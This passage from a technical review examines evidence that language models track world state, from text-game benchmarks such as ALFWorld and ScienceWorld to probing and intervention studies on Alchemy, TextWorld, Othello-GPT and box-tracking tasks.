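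Cui and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra play *Break-In*, a less documented game outside their suite, with its built-in hints turned off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177 the model connected a red hat with the cockerel, reasoning that a cockerel has a red comb. It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel inspected the player's head and let the player in. This is much better evidence of puzzle-solving than a high score in *Zork*, although it is one episode from one run. The advantage of obscurity will not last for any particular game, because later models may train on transcripts of it. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend games that did not exist before the test.

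### Losing track, or not knowing what to do

A player who knows where the hat and the cockerel are can still fail to think of wearing the hat. That is a failure of planning or insight, but the final score does not distinguish it from forgetting where the hat is.

The hints in *TextQuests* help to separate trouble solving puzzles from trouble keeping track of the game's state. They explain puzzles, often cryptically, but do not tell the model where it is or what it is carrying. With the hints, GPT-5 closed about half of the gap between its progress without them and a complete solution, so a good part of its difficulty was probably in knowing what to do. But Phan and colleagues also found failures of memory. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room in which they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to get back down a cliff, which only required reversing the directions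 they had taken on the way up. The full history of the game was in their input each time, though it could exceed 100,000 tokens.

Cui and colleagues looked for such errors automatically. Their program replays a model's commands in the game and compares each one with the true state. It counts a *situated awareness* failure when the model tries to use something that never existed, no longer exists or is in another room. In one ScienceWorld game, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet walked from the workshop to the kitchen and then tried to take a red wire that was still in the workshop. The program counts a *rule learning* failure when the model keeps repeating a command that has failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" for 36 steps in *Zork I*, prompted by the game's reply that its prayers might be answered if it prayed enough.

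GPT-6 Astra made about seven of these errors per Jericho game in its first 100 commands, counting both kinds. Most of its commands were free of them, yet it earned less than half as many points as the walkthrough. This suggests its main weakness was choosing what to do. A study of seven other models is consistent with this. Models with more rule learning failures in the easier games tended to gain less from extra time in Jericho (a rank correlation of −0.82), while the correlation with situated awareness failures was much weaker (−0.39).

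However, these counts miss some failures of state tracking. If a model wrongly represents a door as locked, it may never go near the door, and the program will find no error. The program also cannot detect bad strategy, because a wasted command looks the same as sensible exploration unless one knows what information the model already had.

A more direct method is to pause the game and question the model about the state of the world. Liu and colleagues' TextWorld quiz does this after an agent has finished exploring. Researchers could do the same during play in Jericho and check most answers about where things are against the object tree. If a model answers correctly but makes no progress, it is planning badly. A model that wins but can't answer where it left the lamp is probably following a remembered solution. The questions should go to a separate copy of the conversation, because asking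 about the lamp in the game itself might prompt the model to keep track of it.

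## Training in a simulator compared with training on text

DRRN learned to play *Zork I* inside the game, while GPT-6 Astra was first trained on a vast amount of text. Their scores cannot show which kind of training teaches a model more about the state of a world, because the two systems also differ in size, design and the help they received. In a fair comparison, two copies of one network would get the same amount of data and the same kind of feedback, but only one would learn from a simulated world. Researchers have compared the two kinds of training several times, but rarely with such tight controls, so other differences may also have affected the results.

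### The same rooms in text and in 3D

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs household tasks in a 3D simulator with text games set in the same rooms. The 3D tasks, such as "put a pan on the dining table", come from a collection called ALFRED and run in a simulator called THOR. To make the text games, the researchers described each 3D scene in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, and used TextWorld's engine to build a game from the description. If mug 1 is on desk 2 in the 3D room, it is also on desk 2 in the game.

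In the text game, "go to fridge 1" is a single step. In the 3D version, the agent has to make a series of small moves and turns to reach the fridge, and it sees images instead of sentences. The 3D version also has physical limits that the game lacks, so a pot that fits into the microwave in the game may be too large for it in 3D.

The agent, BUTLER, has three parts, which allow it to use what it learned in the game to act in the 3D room:

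- *Brain* reads text and writes the next command. It is a transformer with a recurrent memory and a queue of recent observations.
- *Vision* runs an object detector on the camera image and puts the results into a template, such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1."
- *Body* turns the command into movements. To go somewhere, it plans the shortest path on a ready-made map of the room.

Reinforcement learning failed because Brain writes its commands word by word and almost never produced a valid one by chance. Brain learned by imitation instead. It played the game, and an expert program supplied the command it should have chosen at each step. This also taught Brain what to do after its own mistakes, which recordings of a good player would rarely show.

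The researchers then compared agents trained in the game, in the 3D rooms, or in a mixture of the two. Each agent trained for 50,000 episodes and was then tested in 3D, with perfect object recognition and navigation in place of Vision and Body. One test set had 140 tasks in the training rooms, with the objects rearranged, and the other had 134 tasks in new rooms.

| Training | Success in familiar rooms | Success in new rooms | Training episodes per second |
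|---|---|---|---|
| 3D only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Text game only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| Mixed, 75% text game | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

The text-trained agent did best in new rooms. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that it could concentrate on the tasks without having to cope with physical failures. The mixed agent's result doesn't fit this explanation well, because three quarters of its training was in the text game and it did no better in new rooms than the agent trained only in 3D. The text-trained agent also led the 3D agent by only 15 tasks out of 134 in new rooms, and the 3D agent led by only nine out of 140 in familiar rooms. Both comparisons use each agent's best result at any point in training, so neither lead is reliable.

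Both agents in this experiment acted in a simulator and learned by imitation, and Brain received its observations as text in both cases. The experiment therefore does not compare a grounded learner with one that only reads. It shows only that a simpler simulator can be a good place to learn a task for use in a more complicated one.

Another experiment comes closer to comparing practice with reading. The researchers trained a copy of Brain on recordings of the expert, using the same number of episodes. In the text game, this copy completed 10% of tasks in familiar rooms and 9% in new ones, compared with 40% and 37% for BUTLER. But BUTLER also tried alternative commands whenever one failed. Without these retries, BUTLER completed 19% and 22%, so the retries account for more than half of the gap. The rest of the gap is fairly good evidence for practice over reading, since the network and the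 expert were the same.

In the 3D rooms, the text-trained Brain's performance depended heavily on perception. With perfect recognition and navigation, the best agents completed 37% of tasks in familiar rooms and 26% in new ones. These rates fell to 19% and 10% with the real Vision and Body. *RoboAgent* (2026) found that household tasks were still easier in text than in images, and identified visual recognition as one of the main limits on planning.

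### What an ALFWorld score means in 2026

Many researchers now use only the text half of ALFWorld, where success rates are close to the maximum. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning and 90% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary training on demonstrations also nearly saturates the benchmark, partly because the test tasks are so similar to the training tasks.

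In *VICT* (2026), reinforcement learning in ALFWorld raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4% to 87%, while the far larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% and 60%. This does not clearly show that training in a simulator works better than training on text, because the small model had been trained on the same kinds of task and the large ones had only a prompt. Newer general models have closed the gap without that training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 91% for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on ALFWorld in *TALES*.

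The set-up also affects scores for models without special training. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports a score of only 20% for Google's Gemma 4 26B with a limit of 30 steps. In *ACCORD* (2026), a Qwen model of similar size completed 81% of 109 tasks with a standard prompt, and 88% when a helper model summarised what earlier actions had revealed about the environment. The comparison within *ACCORD* is more informative than the one between the papers because the main model stayed the same, and it suggests that keeping track of the state was still part of the difficulty.

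A high score is nevertheless poor evidence of state tracking. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script called Patrol that counts where each kind of object lay in the training games and searches those places, most frequent first. To find a bowl, it starts with the cabinets. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, clean and put. Patrol completed all 134 tasks in new rooms, in fewer than ten steps on average, while the expert program supplied with ALFWorld completes 90%. Checking that one fact at each stop was enough, although Shridhar and colleagues had concluded that memorising actions could not work, because an agent without observations completed no tasks.

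Agents trained by reinforcement learning often get an object's location from both the description of the place and, as in Jericho, the list of valid actions, where "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" shows where the bowl is. Chen and Chen tested a 7-billion-parameter model that normally completed 92% of tasks in new rooms. It completed 75% when every observation was blank, 84% when false "take" commands were added to the list, and 24% with both changes. The model therefore needed only one of the two sources intact to do fairly well.

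The same model rarely checked whether its actions had worked. When the simulator made 30% of its attempts to handle objects fail, it immediately repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still completed 87% of tasks, because it recovered later, when the next command it needed was not on the list. A false hint about the object's location lowered its success rate by 27 percentage points. Its training included no such failures or hints, so these tests may partly measure unfamiliarity. Even so, training in a simulator had taught it an effective routine that involved little checking of the world's state.

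### Learning what actions do, then learning to describe it

Zellers and colleagues (2021), in *PIGLeT*, split their model into one part for the world and one for language. The world part, called the *dynamics model*, learns what actions do to objects without using any sentences. They trained it on 280,000 transitions from THOR, the simulator used for ALFRED. Each transition records an action and the attributes of objects before and after it. From these records, the model can learn that a thrown cup breaks if it is glass but not if it is plastic.

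In simplified form, it predicts an object's new attributes o′ as

o′ = D(f(E(o), a))

The dynamics model turns the attributes before an action into a vector, applies a representation of the action to that vector, and turns the result back into attributes. In the first stage of training, the action's representation comes from the simulator's own name for the action. In the second, a language model already trained on ordinary text learns to produce the representation from a sentence such as "The robot throws the cup". The system can then report the result as a list of attributes or as an English sentence. The second stage used only 500 training examples pairing transitions with sentences. So few could be enough because the language model only had to learn how its sentences connect to actions that the dynamics model could already simulate.

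In the main test, a model receives the attributes of some objects and a sentence about an action, and has to predict the attributes afterwards. PIGLeT was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for T5-11B, a text model from Google about 100 times as large. T5-11B received the attributes as text and trained on the same 500 paired examples. Human judges also found PIGLeT's descriptions of what happened more accurate than those from ordinary language models.

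Much of this advantage could come from data about the test domain, since PIGLeT had 280,000 examples of how THOR behaves and T5 had only 500. The test covers what happens in THOR, a simplified world with its own conventions, and reading about real cups would not reveal exactly how cups behave there. A better control would be to train T5 on the same 280,000 transitions written as text. If T5 then reached 81%, the benefit would come from the transitions and not from the separate dynamics model.

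Some evidence suggests that it would improve a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained ordinary language models on ALFWorld transcripts, the models predicted the game's exact next reply more than 99% of the time. That task was different and had more training data, but the result shows that a text model can learn a simulator's rules without a separate module for them.

PIGLeT's grounding is also narrower than the 3D setting suggests. Its dynamics model takes object attributes from the simulator's record, so it does not have to recognise from an image that an object is a cup or that it is made of glass. The result is evidence that learning from records of actions and their effects helps, but it doesn't test whether visual input does.

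### A small agent that practised and a large one that read

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) made the boldest claim for learning through practice. Its text simulator has ten connected locations and 30 tasks from the primary-school science curriculum. In one task, the agent has to find out whether a fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork, connects it in a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, and puts it in the blue box if the bulb lights up or the green box if it doesn't. Unlike in the original TextWorld, things also change without the player doing anything. Heat spreads between objects, and a plant without water dies.

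The agent that practised was DRRN, a design Hausknecht and colleagues had used in Jericho. It had 1.5 million parameters and learned from reward. The large model was Macaw, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had already learned to answer science questions. The researchers trained it further to imitate an expert's commands, using about 211,000 steps from demonstrations in ScienceWorld. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include credit for partial progress.

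| Agent | Main source of training | Parameters | Uses list of valid actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Reward | 1.5 million | Yes | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | Reward | 5.5 million | No | 0.11 |
| CALM | Text, demonstrations and reward | 131 million | No | 0.05 |
| T5-Large | Text and demonstrations | 770 million | Yes | 0.15 |
| Macaw-Large | Text, science questions and demonstrations | 770 million | Yes | 0.17 |
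| Macaw-11B | Text, science questions and demonstrations | 11 billion | Yes | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues took DRRN's score, twice that of a model more than 7,000 times its size, as evidence that agents need to learn in an interactive world. Their appendix weakens this argument, because Macaw-Large, a smaller model with the same kind of training as the 11-billion-parameter Macaw, equalled DRRN's score. If text and demonstrations were the problem, Macaw-Large should have done badly too. Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the larger models did worse because of poorly chosen training settings.

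The large model, Macaw, had also seen demonstrations from the simulator, so it did not learn from text alone. It differed from DRRN mainly in the kind of feedback it received. DRRN could try a command, fail and try another, and its reward came from the same scoring system as the test. Macaw learned from correct solutions and had no practice in recovering from errors. DRRN was also trained separately on each of the 30 tasks, which let it specialise.

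All the scores were low, and neither kind of training clearly produced an understanding of science. Some tasks come in pairs, one with a familiar object such as a fork and one with "unknown substance B", so that the agent can use prior knowledge only in the first. Macaw-11B scored 0.05 on the familiar version of the conductivity task and 0.04 on the unknown one, so knowing which materials conduct barely helped it. DRRN scored 0.07 on the familiar version and 0.20 on the unknown one. On the task of finding a non-living thing, an agent choosing at random from the valid actions scored 0.63, higher than any of the trained agents in the main comparison.

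Later language models showed that a model trained mostly on text can do these experiments. Li and colleagues found that, with no additional training on the game, GPT-4o completed 35% of ScienceWorld tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 66% and GPT-5 68%. Completion rates are a stricter measure than the average scores from 2022, which included partial credit. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 95% on the ScienceWorld part of *TALES*.

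The newer scores show that DRRN's advantage reflected the language models of 2022 and how the researchers trained them, not a permanent limit on what text can teach. They don't prove that training on text alone is enough, because current models also go through reinforcement learning, some of it in interactive environments. Developers also don't publish full lists of what they train on, and ScienceWorld's code has been public since 2022, so a model may have been trained on it.

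### Closer matches

Some recent studies control the comparison much more tightly. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), two versions of an agent start from the same language model and learn from the same expert demonstrations. One only imitates the expert's commands, while the other also learns to predict the game's response to the expert's command and to eight alternatives at each step. It learns, for example, that examining a drawer from the wrong place produces "Nothing happens." In tests with three language models, this added training raised the ALFWorld success rate from 78.1% to 83.6%, from 78.1% to 82.8%, and from 80.5% to 85.9%.

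All three models gained about five points, which is better evidence for learning from consequences than any of the older comparisons. But two of them became much worse at one of the six types of task. The two versions also had different amounts of data. The 21,031 steps of expert play yielded 189,279 additional examples of commands and replies, so some of the gain may come from more exposure to the game's vocabulary and format.

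*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on the same record of actions and results. One trains it to imitate the game's next reply directly, while the other uses reinforcement learning to improve its predictions. In a replication reported in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), the original model completed 15.6% of the harder, out-of-distribution ALFWorld tasks. That fell to 2.1% after direct imitation and rose to 31.8% after reinforcement learning. Because results can depend this much on the training method, a study that tries only one method of simulator training and one of text training provides little evidence about the two in general.

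Agents can learn from a simulator indirectly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that agents learned as much from 1,000 playthroughs with a language model standing in for the environment as from the same amount of real play. That language model had itself been trained on tens of thousands of real playthroughs.

All these agents read text, so the comparisons don't show whether a model understands words better when it can connect them to what it sees. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) studies this using one transformer that processes images and words in a single sequence, and varies what it has to learn. In one task, the model receives an image of a scene and the words for an action, and predicts a representation of the scene afterwards. In another, it receives the result and works backwards. Making these predictions helped the model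 learn words, but only when it also had enough direct training on language. They helped most with words whose meaning depends on an outcome, such as many verbs.

A similar gain can have other causes, as *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) found with a small language model. The model did better than a text-only version when some of its words started with vectors taken from images of the things they name. But these words were also more frequent, so the images might not have caused the gain. To test this, the researcher made artificial images for 1,986 concrete words that had none. Those words should have improved if grounding caused the gain, but they did not. However, each artificial image showed about six of the words together, and the resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.002 for vectors from real images. The artificial vectors may therefore have carried too little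 information about each word to make a difference.

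## Finding the world state inside models trained only on text

Answers and game scores are only indirect evidence of state tracking, and researchers can get more direct evidence by looking inside the model. As a language model processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network changes them. If the activations for "You take the key from the chest" include the fact that the chest is now empty, a separate, much smaller program called a *probe* should be able to learn to read that fact from them. Adhikari and colleagues used a probe on GATA's belief graph, but the method also works on models that nobody designed to keep a record of the world.

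Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to test the claim that a model cannot learn to represent meaning from text alone. They studied BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), both already trained on ordinary written English. They first trained each model further to continue texts about a simulated world, with no other objective. Then they froze the model and trained a probe on the true states of that world, which the model itself never received.

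### Beakers, rooms and unknown facts

One of the two worlds was *Alchemy*, which has seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists what the beakers hold, then gives human-written instructions for pouring, draining and mixing. Suppose the first three beakers hold 1 unit of green, 2 of red and 3 of red. After "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1" and "Mix", the first holds 4 units of brown and the third is empty. The text contains everything needed to work this out, so Alchemy tests state tracking without partial observability.

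The other world was TextWorld, where a player who has not opened a chest cannot know what is in it. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore labelled each fact true, false or unknown. Together the labels describe what linguists call an information state, which is a belief state without the probabilities. TextWorld records what is true but not what a transcript reveals, so its record could not supply the "unknown" label. The researchers instead trained a separate copy of BART to list the true facts from a transcript, and labelled a fact unknown when the copy's prediction was uncertain. The "unknown" label is therefore less exact than the other two.

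To test for a fact such as "the chest is open", the probe uses three parts:

1. The *proposition embedder* turns the fact into a vector. It runs the sentence "the chest is open" through the same language model and averages the activations of its words.
2. The *localizer* chooses where in the text to look. In TextWorld it averages the activations at every mention of the chest. In Alchemy it uses only the opening words that give a beaker's original contents. Those words can still carry news of later events, because BART and T5 process the whole passage at once, so an instruction to drain the third beaker can change the activations for "the third beaker has 3 red".
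3. The *classifier* compares the two vectors and chooses a label.

If e is the vector for the fact and h the vector from the text, the classifier for TextWorld computes a score for each label k,

scoreₖ = eᵀWₖh + bₖ

and picks the highest. Training adjusts only W and b. In Alchemy, where each beaker has exactly one true description, the probe picks the description that matches best.

There are two measures of success. *Entity exact match* is the share of entities, or pairs of entities, for which the probe gets every fact right. *State exact match* is the share of moments at which it gets every fact about the whole world right. The results for T5 and the baselines, in per cent, were:

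| What the answers came from | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, entities | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on ordinary text and on the simulated world's texts | 53.8 | 96.9 | 14.3 | 75.5 |
| T5, trained on ordinary text only | 38.9 | 94.3 | 4.3 | 74.1 |
| Network trained on the simulated world's texts only | 14.4 | 81.2 | 1.5 | 62.8 |
| Random, untrained network | 11.3 | 74.5 | 0.4 | 64.9 |
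| Assuming that nothing has changed | 9.7 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| Guessing each entity's commonest state | 1.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 32.4 |

The probe recovered the complete TextWorld state from T5 almost five times as often as from a random network. Ordinary text unrelated to TextWorld contributed more to this result than the transcripts did. T5 scored 38.9% without training on the transcripts, while a network trained only on the transcripts scored 14.4%.

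### Why the entity scores flatter the model

A program that ignores the text and names each entity's most common state already scores 81.8%, which makes the score of 96.9% less impressive. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed the data and put the score from guessing the most common answer even higher, at 88.5%. Some facts were true in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. The probe on BART did worst on the directions between rooms, getting 11.8% wrong, even though the layout never changed.

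As with the probe on GATA's graph, errors add up quickly across a whole state. With seven beakers and independent errors, 75.5% accuracy per beaker would give 14% accuracy for whole states, which is almost exactly the Alchemy result. The rule that nothing has changed is correct for 62.7% of beakers but never for a whole state, because an instruction nearly always affects at least one beaker and never more than two.

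Kim and Schuster separated the Alchemy cases that require tracking from those that do not. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker still had its original contents, which the text states. In another 24.9%, it had become empty, and an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" shows this regardless of what the beaker held before. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases. In the remaining 12.4%, where it had to combine the original contents with what happened later, it was right only 3.1% of the time.

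The original paper's error analysis fits this well. When the probe on BART got a beaker wrong, it always gave either the original contents or "empty". Its error rate was 13% for beakers that no instruction had touched and 45% for the others. The linear probe therefore provides almost no evidence that these models tracked a beaker through a real change of contents. The TextWorld result is stronger evidence because the whole-state score is far above every baseline, but Kim and Schuster did not split that result into easy and hard cases.

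### Who does the tracking, the model or the probe?

A low score may mean that the probe was too simple. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full BART decoder, which is a large network, to write out the Alchemy state from BART's activations, it got 53.5% of states completely right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The activations may hold the state in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or they may hold only the instructions, from which the decoder learned to compute the state.

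*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) showed with bAbI stories that the second possibility is serious. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed frozen throughout. A linear probe predicted each object's location after every sentence. It was right 42.0% of the time and got none of the 1,200 test stories completely right. Liu then built a decoder that predicted where each person was and who held each object, and learned which sentences change these facts. A fixed rule then determined each object's location: a held object is wherever its holder is, and an object nobody holds stays where it was. This decoder was right 98.1% of the time and got 83% of the stories completely right.

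The activations were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the decoder and its extra training labels. The rule about held objects did little by itself. Accuracy was 46.2% with the same rule but no way to carry facts from one sentence to the next. Qwen's activations at the end of a sentence probably represent what has just happened well, while Liu's decoder did most of the work of tracking facts across sentences. This matters for using probes to detect a model's false statements, because a probe that computes the truth itself may reveal little about the model.

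Li, Nye and Andreas had two replies to the objection that the probe might be working out the world state itself. Their probe was linear, so it had little capacity to compute the consequences of a series of actions. They also trained the same probe on a random network that received the same words, and it did much worse. The second reply is good but incomplete, because a random network also jumbles the content of the text. A probe might be able to compute part of the world state, but only after a trained network has organised the words.

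Another control tries to read the state of one object from the words about a different one. In Alchemy, a probe that did this with beakers did barely better than guessing the most common state, so the information was attached to the right beaker. In TextWorld, reading facts about one entity, such as the chest, from mentions of another, such as the key, lowered T5's entity score only from 94.6% to 93.2%, and its whole-state score from 53.8% to 50.4%. The experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for these small drops. T5 may spread information about the room across all its contents, or the probe may rely on regularities in the games, since the embedder always supplies the fact in question and some facts are nearly always true.

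*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains a separate probe for each fact in a planning problem and reports F1, which combines the share of "true" answers that are correct with the share of true facts found. A probe that calls everything false could have high accuracy when most facts are false, but its F1 would be zero.

### Splicing in an empty beaker

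Even if a fact is present in the activations, the model may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. Li, Nye and Andreas did this in a version of Alchemy with instructions generated from templates. They took two copies of the same description of the beakers, then added an instruction that emptied beaker 1 to the first copy and an instruction that emptied beaker 2 to the second. They ran both through the model and replaced the first copy's activations for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second.

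No text had said that both beakers were empty, but the spliced activations should now represent a world in which they are. If the model uses them, its next instruction should not be to pour, drain or mix anything from either beaker. With T5, 75.4% of continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty. Without the splice, the figures were 37.9% for the first copy and 29.1% for the second. These are well above zero because an instruction about another beaker also counts as consistent. BART showed the same pattern, with 57.7% after the splice and 20.4% and 16.1% without it.

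The splice is good evidence that the models use the activations at those words, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Kim and Schuster object that a "drain" instruction emptied beaker 2 every time, so the splice may have carried over a marker for "drained" rather than a representation of what the beaker holds. A better test would pour part of one beaker into another, so that no single word gives away the result. Li, Nye and Andreas also acknowledge that they did not establish whether errors in the model's representation of the state cause its bad continuations.

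### A board that the model never saw

The board game Othello made a cleaner experiment possible. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from training, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

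Knowing the colour of the disc on each square helps in predicting legal moves, but a move list doesn't show this directly because a disc may change colour many times. A probe with one hidden layer recovered the contents of each square from the trained model with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% for an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% even on the trained model, and the researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

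Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board state from Othello-GPT once the squares were labelled differently. Earlier probes had to label each square black, white or empty. But Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A probe can therefore fail because researchers have described the state in different terms from those the model uses.

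The interventions in these studies were also more convincing than the drained beaker. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. It was lower still, at 0.06, on boards that no legal game can produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and they could also erase a disc. No single word reveals the answer here, so these results are hard to explain unless the model uses a representation of the board.

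However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the model uses both the simpler rule and the board.

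Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including T5 and Llama 2. Instead of training probes to read the board from a model's activations, they learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and found that the two sets matched closely. This match can't be an artifact of a board probe, but it doesn't by itself show that the shared features represent the board. They also tested the models on predicting two moves in a row. After training on the full set of random games, the models had error rates under 0.1% for one move and between about 3% and 6% for two.

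Othello is a favourable case because every move is public, so a player is never uncertain about the board, and because the model trained on millions of games about a single small world. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether general-purpose models with no special training represent uncertainty about a hidden state. The models process symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state can only be inferred from the symbols it produces. A linear probe recovers the correct belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, far better than it recovers shuffled or random beliefs. In one of the processes, though, the correct beliefs and the probabilities of the next symbol are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot distinguish a model that represents the hidden state from one that represents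 only its prediction of the next symbol.

### Boxes without the shortcuts

For ordinary English, Kim and Schuster tested answers instead of activations, using a task designed to remove the shortcuts they had found in Alchemy. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then describes up to 12 operations, such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains" with exactly the right objects. No operation empties a box regardless of what was in it, and general knowledge gives no hint about which box holds objects such as a book, a rock or a brain. In some versions, the examples given to the model share almost no words with the test.

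Kim and Schuster also scored the boxes whose contents had changed separately from those that had not. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the original contents, so they did well on unchanged boxes and failed on the others. The best GPT-3.5 model still gave the complete contents correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. All the GPT-3.5 models had trained on a large amount of code, and Kim and Schuster suggest that training on code helps models learn to track state because a programmer has to follow the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later supported this with openly available models.

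T5 could also learn the task from examples. It was then nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, while a copy that started from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty. T5's earlier training on ordinary text had therefore helped it learn the task, even if the benefit did not show up without further training. But its accuracy fell substantially when the training and test sentences used different wording.

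In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the boxes test underestimates small models because it reads more like a program than a story. They generated short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where one object ended up. People answered 75% of the open questions correctly overall, with 87% correct for the simplest stories and 65% for those with three objects. Models with about 70 billion parameters scored near 100% on simple and complex stories alike. On a version that compares the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong endings, a model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words made little difference.

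The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Drożdż and Heilbron asked for one object's location, which a model may be able to find using only the last sentence about that object. Listing a box's contents requires checking everything that has gone in or out. Choosing the likelier ending is also easier than writing the answer. The comparison with people also favours the models, because participants had 40 seconds to read each story, while a transformer can draw on every earlier word when it answers.

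### When the model works out the answer

A correct answer at the end of a story could come from a state that the model updated sentence by sentence, like the slots of the entity network on bAbI. In a transformer this is hard to do, because each step needs the result of the one before, and the number of layers is fixed. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements and found that they did not go step by step. Instead they combined neighbouring actions, using the fact that

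a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer combines the rearrangements in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and three layers are enough for eight. The intermediate results describe changes and don't depend on the starting order, so a probe that looks for the state after each step may find nothing even though the final answer is right. Some of the models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used the same pairing method to choose among the rest. These models tended to be less reliable on long sequences.

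Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied the boxes task in models trained on ordinary text and code. Unlike BART and T5's encoders, these models process text from left to right, so later events cannot change the activations of earlier words. The researchers placed probes at the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question was about were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model seems to collect the relevant facts once it has the question, rather than keep a full record of all seven boxes. This interpretation calls for some caution because, as with the Othello colours, a different description of the state might have been easier to read. However,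 the probes also failed at other positions in the text.

The study also traced how the model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2". CodeLlama attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the jar, which makes the word "jar" less likely in the answer. When the researchers erased the tag from the activations at the word "jar", the model listed the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model was therefore removing the jar from the whole world and not from Box 2 in particular. Kim and Schuster's test could not reveal this, because each object in it exists only once. Tang and colleagues wrote three new tests in which the method should fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

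| Test | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; remove "the hat from Box 0"; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3; remove the pill from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first test is a little unfair, because the instruction contradicts the story and a reader might take the box number for a mistake, but the second doesn't have this problem. Erasing the tag brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in these two tests, which confirms that the tag caused many of them. Erasing it helped less in the third test, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model made far fewer of these errors. The models gave all their answers without any written reasoning.

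Models can track state much more accurately when they write out the steps. In the task where three people swap places in a line, Rezaee and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time after ten swaps when it answered at once, and 84% when it explained its reasoning first. The model can then read each intermediate state from its own text instead of reconstructing it from the whole story. Researchers have also added the states of worlds such as Alchemy to the training text so that a model learns to produce them.

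## Language models trained on world states or asked to predict them

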